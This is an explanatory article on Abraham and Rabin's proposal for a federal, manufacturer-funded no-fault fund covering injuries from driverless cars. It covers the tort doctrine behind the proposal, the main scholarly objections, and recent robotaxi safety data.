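# Robert Rabin's proposal to make manufacturers pay for automated-vehicle accidents

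## Who is Robert Rabin, and why does he think lawsuits will fail for driverless cars?

Robert L. Rabin is an American scholar of tort law, the law under which an injured person sues whoever wrongfully caused the injury. He has taught at Stanford Law School since 1970. In 2019 he and Kenneth S. Abraham of the University of Virginia proposed that the United States give up lawsuits as the usual remedy for injuries from driverless cars. Instead, the cars' manufacturers would finance a national fund that would compensate injured people without proof that anyone was at fault. The two professors, who are equal co-authors, called the scheme Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility (MER).

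Rabin turned to cars late in his career. In a 2023 interview, Stanford Law School's *Fully Autonomous Vehicles Hit the Streets*, he named tobacco disease, asbestos, opioids and mass disasters as subjects that had tested the boundaries of tort law. He directed a research program on tobacco policy for the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, wrote several articles on the fund Congress created for victims of the September 11, 2001, attacks, and in 2017 published an assessment of the federal agency that regulates auto safety. He also advised the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors that drafts summaries of American law, on its 1998 restatement of products liability. In *Stanford Law Professor Robert Rabin*, he told the school's magazine, *Stanford Lawyer*, that he is interested in the policy but not much in cars themselves.

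### Earlier views on who should pay

"Enterprise" in the scheme's name refers to enterprise liability, the idea that a business should bear the accident costs of its activity, whether or not it was at fault. Rabin and Abraham worked on the idea together long before driverless cars. In the mid-1980s, amid alarm over the price of liability insurance, the American Law Institute commissioned a study of compensation for injuries from products and industrial processes. Paul Weiler of Harvard led the study, and Rabin and Abraham were among its reporters. It appeared in 1991, but the Institute's council declined to put its recommendations up for debate.

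Two years later, Abraham, Rabin and Weiler (1993) defended it in *Enterprise Responsibility for Personal Injury*. Much of what they recommended looks like the opposite of MER. American courts recognize three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in a single unit, such as a soda bottle that explodes, and the maker pays without proof of carelessness (strict liability). A design defect affects the whole product line. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger that the maker knew of or should have known of. The three thought design claims needed a limit, since almost any product can hurt someone. They recommended weighing a design's risks against its benefits and requiring a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible and safer way to have built the product. Under this test, a gas tank that ruptures in a crash is not defective if every other position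 for it would have been more dangerous. They liked the test because it gave a jury something concrete to compare.

They also opposed caps on damages, which most hurt the people with the worst injuries, and they called the abolition of tort law a "political nonstarter." They modeled compensation without proof of fault on workers' compensation, under which employers pay for workplace injuries and employees give up the right to sue. They admired it for spending more of its money on victims and less on lawyers, but they recommended extending it only through voluntary pilot programs in hospitals.

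*Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Abraham and Rabin, 2019) departs from nearly all of this. It proposes dropping the design test for driverless cars, barring most of their victims from suing, and capping some of what the fund would pay. The caps are less of a departure than they first appear, because the hospital trials would also have limited benefits in exchange for dropping proof of fault. In 1993 the authors wanted hospitals, not individual doctors, to answer for malpractice because an institution can plan and learn from its accidents. Abraham and Rabin choose the car manufacturer for much the same reason.

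Rabin's *Some Thoughts on the Ideology of Enterprise Liability* (1996) is a better guide to the later proposal. It asks why enterprise liability spread so widely in American law and then retreated. Making a business pay for accidents serves two purposes. The business can spread the cost over its customers, which a victim cannot do, and it has a reason to prevent accidents. These purposes conflict when the victim could most easily have avoided the harm. Makers of carving knives could spread the cost of kitchen accidents, but courts do not make them pay for ordinary ones, because the cook can avoid them by being careful. The requirement that a product have a "defect" excludes such cases. Concerns about fairness had also narrowed liability. In 1982 New Jersey's supreme court held asbestos makers liable for not warning of dangers even if they could not have known of them at the time of sale,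 but two years later it limited the ruling to asbestos.

A passenger in a driverless car can do nothing to avoid a crash, so one of the main reasons for sparing the manufacturer no longer applies. It still applies in part to pedestrians and cyclists, who can be careless, and Abraham and Rabin would exclude the most blatant cases of such carelessness from the fund.

By 2005, Rabin had come to doubt that legislatures would replace tort law with any broad alternative. Sixteen states had adopted no-fault auto insurance by the mid-1970s, but the movement then stalled. In *The Renaissance of Accident Law Plans Revisited* (2005), Rabin recounts that later schemes covered only small groups: coal miners with black lung disease, children injured by vaccines, newborns with neurological injuries in two states, and the victims of September 11. He attributed the failures partly to stalemate among interest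 groups and partly to the lack of a convincing reason why one class of victims should collect without proving fault while others had to sue. For example, the 100 people killed in a 2003 Rhode Island nightclub fire were as innocent as the victims of terrorism, and their families were just as unlikely to recover their losses in court.

MER raises the same question of why a pedestrian hit by a driverless car should collect almost automatically when one hit by an ordinary car must prove that the driver was careless. Abraham and Rabin do not address the question in those terms, so their answer has to come from their argument that, for driverless cars, looking for fault or defect stops being a sensible way to decide who pays.

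### From careless drivers to defective software

The argument depends on how much of the driving a human still does. SAE International, an engineering society, grades vehicles from Level 0, where the human does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself wherever a human could. At Level 2, the system does part of the driving while the human watches the road. At Level 3, the system also watches the road some of the time, but the human must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 car doesn't need a human on standby, but it can drive itself only in certain places and conditions. Abraham and Rabin call Levels 4 and 5 "highly automated vehicles" and everything below them "conventional," including Level 3 cars, which often drive themselves.

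Most claims over car crashes today rest on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. A driver who looks at a phone and hits someone is liable, and the driver's insurer pays. Crashes injured about 2.44 million people in the United States in 2015, and federal regulators have related 94 percent of crashes to human choice or error. Claims against manufacturers provide very little of the compensation. Without a driver, there is hardly anyone left to be negligent. In March 2018, an Uber car in autonomous mode killed a woman walking her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. Even though the car was driving itself, Rabin's comments in Stanford Law School's *Uber Self-Driving Cars, Liability, and Regulation* (2018) began with conventional tort principles and the conduct of the safety driver. A car with an empty front seat has no safety driver whose conduct can be judged.

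The victim must then sue the manufacturer, which is much harder than suing another driver. In 1993 Abraham and colleagues observed that tort law mainly helps people hurt in car crashes, because another driver's carelessness is fairly easy to document. They contrasted this with product injuries, citing a RAND study which found that, of every 100 people seriously injured while using a consumer product, 20 thought of suing, five consulted a lawyer, two filed suit and one collected. The figure overstates the injustice, because many of the other 99 had no valid claim.

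Warnings matter a great deal at Level 3, where the car must hand control back to a person. If the alert does not sound as designed, the victim has a simple claim for a manufacturing defect. If the software never detected that a person needed to take over, the claim becomes a dispute over the quality of the algorithm. At Levels 4 and 5 nobody has to take over, so Abraham and Rabin conclude that warning claims will drop out "by definition." That is slightly too strong, because in a footnote they expect the law of warnings to settle who is liable when an owner sends the car out despite a hurricane alert, though such cases would be few.

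Design claims are the central issue. In the article's main example, a Level 3 car fails to detect a cyclist because of the sky and sun in the background, and hits her. Besides proving that the car did not detect her, she must identify a reasonable alternative design, presumably one that would have detected her and reacted in time. Her expert might propose an extra sensor, or software trained on more pictures of riders against a bright sky. The manufacturer may reply that the sensor was not ready when it sold the car, or cost too much, or that software more sensitive to cyclists would also brake for shadows and cause other crashes. The jury has to compare the two designs for risk, usefulness and feasibility, and divide the responsibility if the cyclist was also careless.

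Abraham and Rabin accept that courts can handle this at Level 3, with some strain. They are less sure that courts can handle a case where a child dashes into the road. At some point no car could have been engineered to react fast enough, and they ask what criteria a court would use to find that point.

They argue that the comparison has no clear answer at Levels 4 and 5. If most cars run much the same software, the plaintiff has no alternative design to compare with the one that failed. Where designs do differ, they differ in algorithms that only specialists understand and that companies may protect as trade secrets. Engineers also use machine learning to keep revising the driving software with data from the road, so the version involved in a crash may soon be replaced.

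These reasons vary in strength. The first two conflict, because software cannot be both largely uniform and full of obscure differences, and if the differences are real, the plaintiff has something to compare. Secrecy makes a lawsuit more expensive, but a judge can order disclosure under seal. Retraining seems the most serious. A court that follows the 1993 test asks what was feasible when the manufacturer put the product on the market. If the June version does see riders against the sun, it is a working alternative design, but it proves only what the company had learned by June. Whether the company should have learned it sooner depends on how it gathered data and when it released updates, which a lay jury would struggle to judge. It is also unclear which date counts for a car that receives new software every few weeks.

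Some states also let plaintiffs prove a defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. In 1994, California's supreme court limited this test to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience, which excludes most technical claims. Abraham and Rabin, who had rejected the test altogether in 1993, say that once software causes nearly all the injuries, this limit will not be a rational reason to refuse compensation.

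The authors argue that design litigation will become "needlessly contentious and costly" when very few crashes raise any other issue. They don't show that a jury could never decide such a case. Their objection is that these lawsuits are expensive and poorly suited to driverless cars. This objection gets stronger as the share of driverless cars grows, so the authors would keep ordinary tort law until roughly a quarter of registered vehicles are highly automated.

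### Doubts about the federal regulator

As of 2019, Abraham and Rabin had little faith in the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), although a government agency with its own engineers might judge software better than juries do. NHTSA had come to rely on recalls, which provoke less opposition than new safety standards. Its notable recent standards were either ordered by Congress or, like the one for electronic stability control, issued after a delay that led to many deaths.

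The agency did not manage recalls well either. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general reviewed its handling of General Motors' faulty ignition switches. The auditors found that the agency gave manufacturers too little guidance on what to report and did not follow up on the data it received. Its staff lacked training in statistics, so they had no clear priorities. These failures involved mechanical parts, and the authors saw no reason to expect the agency to do better with software. They thought it needed more money, better-trained people and bolder leadership, but would get none of them in the political climate of the time.

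This criticism limits what they can propose. In 1993 they were willing to give companies a limited defense for complying with an agency's standards, but they now conclude that the threat of liability must continue to provide part of the pressure for safety. Any replacement for lawsuits must therefore make manufacturers pay when their cars hurt people, rather than only insure victims and leave safety to the regulator.

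### Two replies to the argument

The authors acknowledge, again in a footnote, that driverless cars record what they do, and that such data, like an aircraft's black box, may make the causes of accidents easier to find. By 2023 Rabin had taken a firmer position. When a Stanford Law School interviewer asked whether recordings would make liability easier to assign, he answered that it would be harder to determine what went wrong. He said the legal issue would be whether a better software design had been available, which judges and juries are not well equipped to assess.

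The footnote and the interview conflict less than they seem to, because a recording can show that the car never classified the shape ahead as a cyclist but cannot show by itself what another design would have done. Rabin's answer still concedes too little. An expert could test another design by running the recorded sensor data through a different version of the software to see whether it brakes. The plaintiff would need access to the manufacturer's systems, and the parties would still dispute whether the other version was feasible in time. But in a case like the cyclist's, good records could remove much of the guesswork that the argument for abandoning the design test relies on.

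Mark Geistfeld, another torts scholar, would keep the test but change how courts apply it. Under his 2017 proposal, as Abraham and Rabin describe it, a manufacturer would not be liable for a design defect if testing before sale showed that its car was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles and if it had warned consumers about the remaining risk. A judge would look at the car's crash rate, so no one would need to analyze its algorithm in court.

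Abraham and Rabin object that the standard is too lenient. "Twice as safe" means half as many accidents, but they cite forecasts that automation will eliminate 80 to 90 percent of accidents, which would make the cars five to ten times as safe. Almost any driverless car would therefore pass. They add that the law has never excused a design because it improves on an obsolete one. A chainsaw with a badly designed trigger guard may be defective even if it is twice as safe as a saw with no guard.

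The chainsaw example is a fair point about existing doctrine. The objection that Geistfeld's benchmark is too lenient depends on forecasts, and the benchmark would be demanding if driverless cars turned out only modestly safer than human drivers. The authors also acknowledge that he meant it for a transitional period and expected a different one once autonomous cars became the norm. They would keep ordinary tort law for most of that period, so the two proposals compete less directly than the rebuttal implies. A later benchmark could compare each model with other driverless cars, which would answer much of the complaint about obsolete designs.

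Geistfeld's proposal weakens the claim that the defect test cannot work for driverless cars, since a statistical version might. It does much less for the cyclist. If the car that hit her met the benchmark, she would have no design claim, and a warning to the car's buyer would not have helped her. A manufacturer whose car already met the benchmark would also save nothing on design claims by making its next model safer. Abraham and Rabin's case against the lawsuit is stronger on compensation and the incentive to improve than on the difficulty of proof.

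## How would the manufacturer-funded scheme work?

Congress would have to create MER by statute, and the statute would override any conflicting state law. Abraham and Rabin reject a state-by-state approach because some states would adopt the scheme while others kept negligence suits or their own no-fault rules. Even the adopting states might set different benefits, although a car carries the same risk in each state. Abraham and Rabin also think that differences between states' product liability laws bother manufacturers as much as the size of the liability does, so a single rule would appeal to them.

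The scheme would start only when 25 percent of registered vehicles were driverless, meaning Level 4 or 5. Abraham and Rabin call the figure a placeholder and say the best number may depend on which level comes to dominate the market. Until then, driverless cars would cause few accidents, and nobody could foresee all the problems those accidents would raise. *The Future is Almost Here* (Abraham and Rabin, 2019) adds that waiting leaves time to see which forms of transport develop. In 2023 Rabin told Stanford Law School that the plan was still theoretical for this reason.

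The scheme would also need a definition of a driverless car, which is hard to write because one car can have several features with different levels of automation. Rabin and his co-author suggest listing core features that must be highly automated. They considered letting manufacturers choose which models to enroll for the first five to ten years, but feared that a company facing many lawsuits over a design would enroll its later models to save legal costs instead of fixing the design. They exclude Level 3 cars because the fund would have to determine whether the human or the system was to blame for each crash.

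### Which injuries the fund would cover

Under the scheme, a cyclist injured by a driverless car that failed to detect her against the sun would only have to show that her injury was one "arising out of the operation" of the car. This test requires a real causal link between the car's operation and the injury, but not a defect or carelessness, so she would not have to identify a better sensor or better software. The same test would apply to the car's passengers and to pedestrians, motorcyclists and bystanders.

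The link would be missing if a pedestrian stepped directly in front of the car, or if a cyclist rode into the back of it while it was stopping properly. Abraham and Rabin expect such cases to be rare. But Ellen Bublick, who reviewed the proposal for the online journal Jotwell in 2018, thought it would be hard to decide when to attribute an accident to the car, because rain, snow, road design and the behavior of nearby vehicles also contribute to crashes.

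Weather seems easier to handle than careless pedestrians. A driverless car that skids on a wet road and hits someone is still operating, and the proposal does not list weather as an exclusion. But a child who dashes into the road also moves directly in front of the car. If the fund pays only some of these claims, its staff will have to decide, as a court would, when no car could have reacted in time.

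The fund would not pay for injuries caused by the owner's negligence, such as failing to install a software update, tinkering carelessly with the software or neglecting maintenance. It also would not pay if the owner's modifications to the car caused the accident. The fund would have to prove the owner's negligence. A passenger or pedestrian hurt in this way would apparently have to sue the owner and prove negligence. The proposal expressly allows such suits when the owner is a ride-hailing or rental company. Few victims would be in this position if cars updated themselves, but many more would be if manufacturers left updates to owners.

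The scheme does not cover property damage. Most owners insure their cars and homes, and the proposal would also end the manufacturer's tort liability for such damage, since an insurer could seldom justify the expense of proving a defect. A manufacturer would owe the fund nothing for damage to other cars, however often its own cars caused it. This exclusion is large. Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, put the economic cost of crashes in the United States in 2019 at $340 billion, of which property damage made up $115 billion and medical care $31 billion.

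### Making a claim

An injured cyclist would get the vehicle owner's insurance details, as after a crash today, and send her claim to that insurer. The insurer would forward the claim and supporting documents to the fund, which would pay in full, pay in part or refuse. The fund would be a small federal office. *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, the authors' own 2018 summary for Bloomberg Law, places it most likely in the Department of Transportation. The fund would make payments through the insurer, which would earn a commission whether or not the claim succeeded. Federal flood insurance works similarly, with the government bearing the risk and private insurers handling the paperwork.

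If the fund refused her claim, the cyclist could take it to an official in her state who would act as an administrative law judge. The judge would review the facts afresh, using only documents where possible. Either side could then appeal to a federal district court, which could reverse the decision only if it was arbitrary, capricious or contrary to law. No jury would hear the case. Abraham and Rabin admit that hearings in some no-fault programs have become adversarial, but they expect fewer disputes here because few claims should depend on anyone's discretion.

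Using the owner's insurer as go-between creates a conflict of interest that the proposal does not discuss. If the crash happened because the owner skipped an update, the fund would owe nothing, and the owner's liability insurer might have to pay instead. That same insurer would prepare the file the fund must use to prove the owner's negligence. The fund could reduce the problem by getting the car's records directly from the manufacturer, but the manufacturer would benefit if the owner were found negligent, because it finances the fund's payments.

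### What the fund would pay

The scheme would pay medical bills without an overall limit, lost wages up to $1 million, and up to $500,000 for certain permanent or long-term injuries. A schedule would set the amounts for these injuries, as workers' compensation does for the loss of a limb, but at more generous levels. Patients would make small copayments, for example $25 for a doctor's visit and at most 10 percent of a hospital bill, up to about $1,000. If the victim died, the heirs would receive up to $1 million, depending on their age and relationship to the victim.

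To see how the limits work, suppose the cyclist is 45, earns $80,000 a year and will never work again. She loses $1.6 million in wages over 20 years, ignoring raises and inflation. Her medical care costs $400,000, and the scheduled amount for her permanent injury is $300,000.

| Type of loss | Limit | Her loss | Fund pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | None, less copayments | $400,000 | About $400,000 |
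| Lost wages | $1 million | $1,600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Permanent injury | $500,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Total | | $2,300,000 | About $1,700,000 |

She would be left without $600,000 of her wages. Abraham and Rabin acknowledge that the losses of young victims and high earners could exceed the limit. They set it partly out of fairness to low-income buyers, who would pay the same premium in the price of a car as richer buyers but would rarely lose so much in wages. Buyers could pay extra for a higher limit, perhaps $10 million, which would also protect other people injured by their car. People without a driverless car could buy extra cover from the fund. The cyclist would be fully paid only if she or the car's owner had bought enough extra cover before the accident.

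Rabin and his co-author say the benefits should fully compensate "the vast majority" of victims. The crash data largely support this for wages and medical bills. According to Blincoe and colleagues, 86 percent of the 4.5 million people hurt or killed in 2019 had only minor injuries, and their lost paid work averaged about $2,300. Among survivors with critical injuries, the average was about $306,000, still well below the limit. An individual's costs can be three or more times the average, so some of these survivors would exceed the limit.

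The claim is weaker for deaths. Each death in the same data cost an average of about $1 million in paid work and another $367,000 in unpaid work at home, such as child care. The heirs lose less than this, since the victim would have spent some of the income, but a maximum of $1 million would probably not cover many families' losses. The claim also depends on what counts as a loss. Someone whose broken leg hurt for months and then healed would be compensated for medical bills and lost wages but probably not for the pain, because the schedule covers only lasting injuries.

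The fund would pay before health insurance, sick leave or workers' compensation, and any insurer that had already paid the victim's bills could claim the money back. If those other sources paid first, the manufacturer would avoid much of the cost of a crash, though the scheme would be simpler.

### Giving up the right to sue

In return for these benefits, the cyclist would lose her right to sue the manufacturer for ordinary damages, even if she could prove a defect. MER would be her exclusive remedy. This rule would also cover parts unrelated to automation, such as brakes that fail or fuel injectors that start a fire. If a car's brakes failed and its software then failed to stop it safely, both would have contributed to the crash. If victims could still sue over the brakes, they and manufacturers would argue over which remedy applied.

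The exclusive remedy also saves money that would otherwise go to lawyers, though how much is uncertain. Abraham and Rabin cite a 1991 RAND study estimating that a pure no-fault system for ordinary car accidents would cut transaction costs only from 33 to 26 percent. The saving should be larger for driverless cars, because it would avoid disputes between software experts rather than disputes about who ran a red light.

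Victims could still bring two kinds of lawsuit. They could seek punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, where state law allowed them. This exception is meant for scandals such as Takata's defective airbags and General Motors' ignition switches, where the ordinary threat of liability evidently did not deter the companies. Victims could also sue outsiders who caused the crash, such as a hacker, a vandal who dropped something from an overpass, or an authority responsible for a badly designed road. A footnote mentions the fund's right to recover money in road cases, which suggests that the fund would pay the victim first and pursue the outsider afterward.

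The exception for punitive damages would bring back some of the differences between states that the federal statute is meant to remove. It would also give victims with serious injuries a reason to search a manufacturer's engineering records for evidence of misconduct. These searches would be expensive for manufacturers, but if victims are paid without any inquiry into what went wrong, the scheme needs another way to expose a company that knew about a danger and hid it.

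### How the fund would charge manufacturers

At first, each manufacturer would contribute according to its annual market share. Once the fund had enough data, it would switch to experience rating, under which each company's contribution would depend on how often its cars injure people and how much those injuries cost.

Suppose two companies sell the same number of cars. In one year the fund pays $30 million to people injured by the first company's cars and $70 million to people injured by the second's. If the fund charges by market share, each company owes $50 million, so the safer company pays $20 million more than its cars cost the fund and the other pays $20 million less. If the fund uses experience rating, which bases each company's charge on the payouts for its own cars, they owe $30 million and $70 million.

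Now suppose the second company could spend $15 million on better sensors and reduce its payouts from $70 million to $50 million. The improvement is worth making because it prevents more in losses than it costs. If the companies split the bill by market share, however, the total falls from $100 million to $80 million, and each company's share falls from $50 million to $40 million. The second company has spent $15 million to save $10 million, while its rival saves $10 million without spending anything. Under experience rating, the second company saves the full $20 million and comes out $5 million ahead. With more companies in the market, each would keep even less of its own savings under the market-share method.

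The fund could reward a company for being safer than its competitors only after adopting experience rating. Abraham and Rabin do not say how much data it would need first. A small manufacturer might have no serious injuries one year and two the next, so a rate based on so few injuries would reflect luck more than safety.

*Navigating the future* (Totaro and Raso, 2025) outlines a looser federal fund that might charge companies by the number of miles their automated vehicles drive. Mileage measures exposure to accidents better than sales do, but two companies with equal mileage would still pay the same even if one company's cars injured more people. Manufacturers could also choose whether to participate, which risks the selective enrollment that Abraham and Rabin feared.

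### Why charge the manufacturer and not the owner?

Charging manufacturers gives the people who make the design decisions a direct reason to make cars safer. A simpler plan would require owners to insure themselves and their passengers, as some states already do for ordinary cars. The objection is that owners have no control over how a driverless car drives, so higher premiums could influence safety only indirectly. Buyers would have to compare insurance quotes before choosing a car, and manufacturers would have to work out how many sales they had lost because of those quotes and redesign their cars in response.

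The manufacturer could compare the cost of an improvement with the payments it would avoid. It would also have a reason to study accidents that nobody yet knows how to prevent. Abraham and Rabin give the example of cars that warn each other by radio. If one car's radio fails and another car hits it, the second car's manufacturer would still pay for injuries to that car's passengers, so it would gain by designing cars that could cope when another car's radio fails. A negligence rule would not give it this incentive, since its own equipment worked.

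They also use this reasoning to set aside the "trolley problem," or whether a car should hit a utility pole and endanger its passengers or swerve and endanger pedestrians. The manufacturer would pay for the injuries either way, so the fund would not have to judge the choice. But the choice could still be unacceptable. For example, a company that minimized its contributions might program its cars to avoid people with high wages, if it could identify them. The proposal leaves room for regulators to impose a rule if manufacturers choose badly.

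Their claim that manufacturers would bear the cost of accidents is also too strong. Blincoe and colleagues value a death at $11.3 million, including the value of the lost life. They base this on a federal figure that reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks. The fund would charge the manufacturer little more than $1 million for the same death, and a company comparing that charge with the price of a better sensor would spend too little on safety. Courts do not necessarily award $11.3 million either, so the comparison does not show that lawsuits would be a better deterrent. MER would make manufacturers pay for more injuries than tort law does, but often pay less for the worst ones.

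David Vladeck of Georgetown University agrees that victims should not have to prove a defect, but would make more companies pay. In *Machines Without Principals*, Vladeck (2014) imagines a driverless car programmed to put avoiding people above all else. It brakes only gently and hits a woman, and nobody can trace the failure to a flaw in its manufacture or design. He would have courts impose strict liability in such cases. Under what he calls common enterprise liability, the car's manufacturer and the makers of its components would be jointly liable, so the victim could collect the full amount from any of them. Suppliers of sensors and software would then share the cost and have a reason to improve their products.

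Abraham and Rabin describe Vladeck's proposal as strict liability for all injuries from driverless cars, but he limits it to accidents that cannot reasonably be attributed to a defect. He also rejects a no-fault fund and wants courts to run the system. Their disagreement over component makers is narrower. Vladeck worries that a manufacturer could not recover its costs from a supplier without evidence that the component was defective. Abraham and Rabin answer that the two companies can settle this in advance by contract, with the supplier either promising to reimburse the manufacturer or accepting a lower price for the part.

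A contract solves the problem of proof if the manufacturer can bargain for one. A small carmaker that depends on a single software supplier may have to accept whatever terms it offers. *The Future is Almost Here* suggests, as a partial solution, that a technology company such as Google could pay into the fund in place of the traditional carmaker if it became the dominant maker of the vehicles.

### Collisions with conventional cars

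These rules are simplest when every car in a crash is driverless, but at first few crashes between cars would be like that. If a quarter of all cars were driverless and every car were equally likely to hit any other, 37.5 percent of two-car collisions would involve one driverless and one conventional car, and only about 6 percent would involve two driverless cars. The real proportions would depend on how much and how safely each type was driven.

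Abraham and Rabin consider three ways to treat people in a conventional car who are injured in a collision with a driverless one:

- **Keep tort law.** The victims would have to prove a defect in the driverless car, with all the difficulties that the scheme is supposed to avoid.
- **Let them claim from the fund.** The driverless car's manufacturer would pay regardless of fault, which would encourage it to build cars that can avoid bad drivers. But its customers would bear the cost of injuries to people who had contributed nothing, some of whom had caused the crash by driving drunk or distracted.
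- **Make owners of conventional cars insure themselves.** They would get the same benefits from their own policies. The manufacturer would lose the incentive to protect them, and some owners would break the law and go without insurance, as 13 percent of drivers did in 2015.

In the article, the authors do not choose among these options. They answer more of the objections to the second than to the others, suggesting that Congress could give buyers of driverless cars a temporary tax credit and that the fund could refuse claims from egregiously negligent drivers when the driverless car played hardly any part in the accident. But in their summary for Bloomberg Law, they say that either the second or the third option would be better than keeping tort law. The second fits their reasoning best, since they chose to charge manufacturers in order to make them prevent accidents.

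Passengers in a driverless car hit by a careless human driver would claim from the fund. Under the rule Abraham and Rabin prefer, they could not sue the driver. The manufacturer would then pay even if its car had been waiting at a red light. If Congress found this unacceptable, Abraham and Rabin would let passengers sue the driver for losses above the fund's limits.

An article published by the Cato Institute proposes making automakers responsible for accidents involving all cars, including those with human drivers. This would remove the need for separate rules when automated and human-driven cars collide. But manufacturers would also have to pay for a great deal of bad driving that they cannot yet prevent, whereas Abraham and Rabin base their case on cars no longer having drivers.

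## What are the main objections, and how have the scheme's assumptions held up?

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thought the scheme "sensible" for the way Americans use cars today, but doubted that they would keep using them that way. In *Commuting to Mars* (2019), a response in the same law review, he suggested that Abraham and Rabin had imagined new cars in an otherwise unchanged world. The title refers to 1950s science fiction in which businessmen fly to Mars for work while social customs stay the same.

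### Who owns the cars?

Calo expected companies or cities to own fleets of driverless cars and sell rides. MER mostly assumes that individuals own and insure their cars, which is one reason it leaves out property damage. He also pointed out that earlier forecasts had failed. In the 1990s the Department of Transportation expected the intelligence to be in the road, with cars following virtual rails, and it funded a demonstration in California in 1997. If highways had developed that way, a fund aimed at each manufacturer's design choices would have been of little use.

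Abraham and Rabin replied in *The Future is Almost Here* that ownership makes no important difference. A ride-hailing company would also have to choose between insuring its vehicles and bearing the losses itself, and they saw no reason for a technology company to respond to liability differently from a carmaker. They also thought it would be fairly easy to identify a vehicle's dominant maker, which would pay into the fund.

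So far Calo has been right about ownership. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, belongs to Google's parent company and keeps its cars instead of selling them. By October 2026 it was operating in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*. It fits its own computers and sensors to vans from another manufacturer, and Uber manages the fleet in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo acts as the legal operator in every market and accepts liability for its driving system, according to *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, from the transportation newsletter Changing Lanes. That makes Waymo the obvious company to charge, so Abraham and Rabin's answer works here even though several companies share the work.

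Ownership still matters more than Rabin's proposal assumes. Someone hurt because of an owner's poor maintenance would have to sue the owner. If Waymo both owns the vehicle and finances the fund, the victim would still have to sue Waymo. Waymo would also have a reason to blame its software instead of its mechanics, because the fund's payments have limits that a jury's award may not.

Under Rabin's proposal, an injured person would file a claim through the owner's insurer, but Texas, for example, lets robotaxi operators insure themselves. A self-insured operator would then prepare the file on a crash its own car caused. Congress could solve this by letting victims file directly with the fund.

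A market with few companies also changes how the fund's charges would work. The fund would first charge manufacturers by market share, which it would have to measure in cars on the road or miles driven, since Waymo sells no cars. Suppose one company drives 95 percent of the miles and its cars cause $95 million in injuries. A small rival drives the other 5 percent, but its cars injure people four times as often per mile and cause $20 million. If they split the $115 million by mileage, the large company pays about $109 million and the rival about $6 million. Preventing $10 million in injuries would save the rival only $500,000, but it would save the large company $9.5 million. Experience rating would therefore matter most for small companies, though their records are the least reliable basis for it.

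### How far away is the 25 percent threshold?

The United States has roughly 280 million registered vehicles, so the scheme would start once about 70 million of them were driverless. In October 2026, Waymo reportedly had 4,000 vehicles and wanted 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It hoped to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

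| Fleet | Vehicles | Share of 280 million |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, October 2026 | 4,000 | 0.0014% |
| Waymo's target for the end of 2026 | 8,000 | 0.003% |
| Waymo's target for the end of 2027 | 20,000 | 0.007% |
| Threshold for MER | 70,000,000 | 25% |

Waymo's fleet would have to grow 17,500-fold to reach the threshold on its own. Americans buy about 16 million new vehicles a year, so reaching the threshold would take more than four years even if every new vehicle were driverless.

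Registrations are a poor measure for fleets, however, because a robotaxi is on the road most of the day. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts Waymo's driving at 50 million miles a quarter, or roughly 50,000 miles a year for each car, more than four times the average for an American vehicle. If every driverless car drove four times as much as an ordinary one, driverless cars would account for a quarter of all miles at only 8 percent of registrations. By the time they reached 25 percent of registrations, they would be doing 57 percent of the driving, and courts would already have been handling many of the lawsuits the scheme is meant to replace.

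Abraham and Rabin called their figure a placeholder, so they could switch to miles without changing anything else. Miles also capture the risk to people outside the car, such as cyclists, who can be hit even by an empty car. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, but drove nearly half of its miles there without a passenger.

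### Would the charge slow down safer cars?

If manufacturers have to pay for every injury, they will raise prices, and some buyers may keep driving more dangerous cars. Ellen Bublick's review for Jotwell credits Abraham and Rabin with facing this problem and suggesting government subsidies. How serious this problem is depends on how safe automated cars are, and the evidence on that is much better than in 2019.

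In March 2026 Waymo published results for 170.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel through December 2025. Waymo found that its cars had 92 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same cities, and 82 percent fewer causing any injury, Changing Lanes reports. Newer figures in October showed no decline in this advantage as the fleet grew, according to El Español.

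Waymo made the comparison itself, and it is weak evidence about deaths alone, because human drivers in the United States kill roughly one person per 100 million miles and would be expected to cause only one or two deaths over that distance. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead of crash reports. It compared 25 million driverless miles in Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco with more than 500,000 claims from 200 billion miles of human driving. Waymo's cars caused less injury and property damage, according to Daily Journal's *EV litigation, regulation will continue changing* (2024). But liability claims leave out many injuries for which someone else was clearly to blame, and MER would pay for some of those. Snow is also rare in all four cities.

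Waymo's results do not apply to every company. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin reported 15 crashes in about 800,000 paid miles through mid-March 2026. Changing Lanes calculates that this is about four times the rate of minor collisions that Tesla gives for human drivers. Fifteen crashes are too few for a firm conclusion, and Tesla withholds the descriptions that would show how serious they were. Still, Tesla's record raises doubt about Abraham and Rabin's expectation that almost any driverless car would pass Mark Geistfeld's "twice as safe" benchmark. Tesla's cars might not pass, while Waymo's would pass easily, at five to six times as safe.

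The charge would discourage buyers if it exceeded what they save on liability insurance. Suppose the injuries connected with an ordinary car cost $1,000 a year, of which the driver's liability insurance pays $400 and victims and their health insurers bear the rest. If a driverless car causes 82 percent fewer injuries, they cost $180. Even if the manufacturer pays for all of them and adds the cost to the price, the buyer saves $220. If the car is only twice as safe, the charge is $500 and the buyer pays $100 more than the driver of an ordinary car. A subsidy would then be needed only for the driverless car that is twice as safe.

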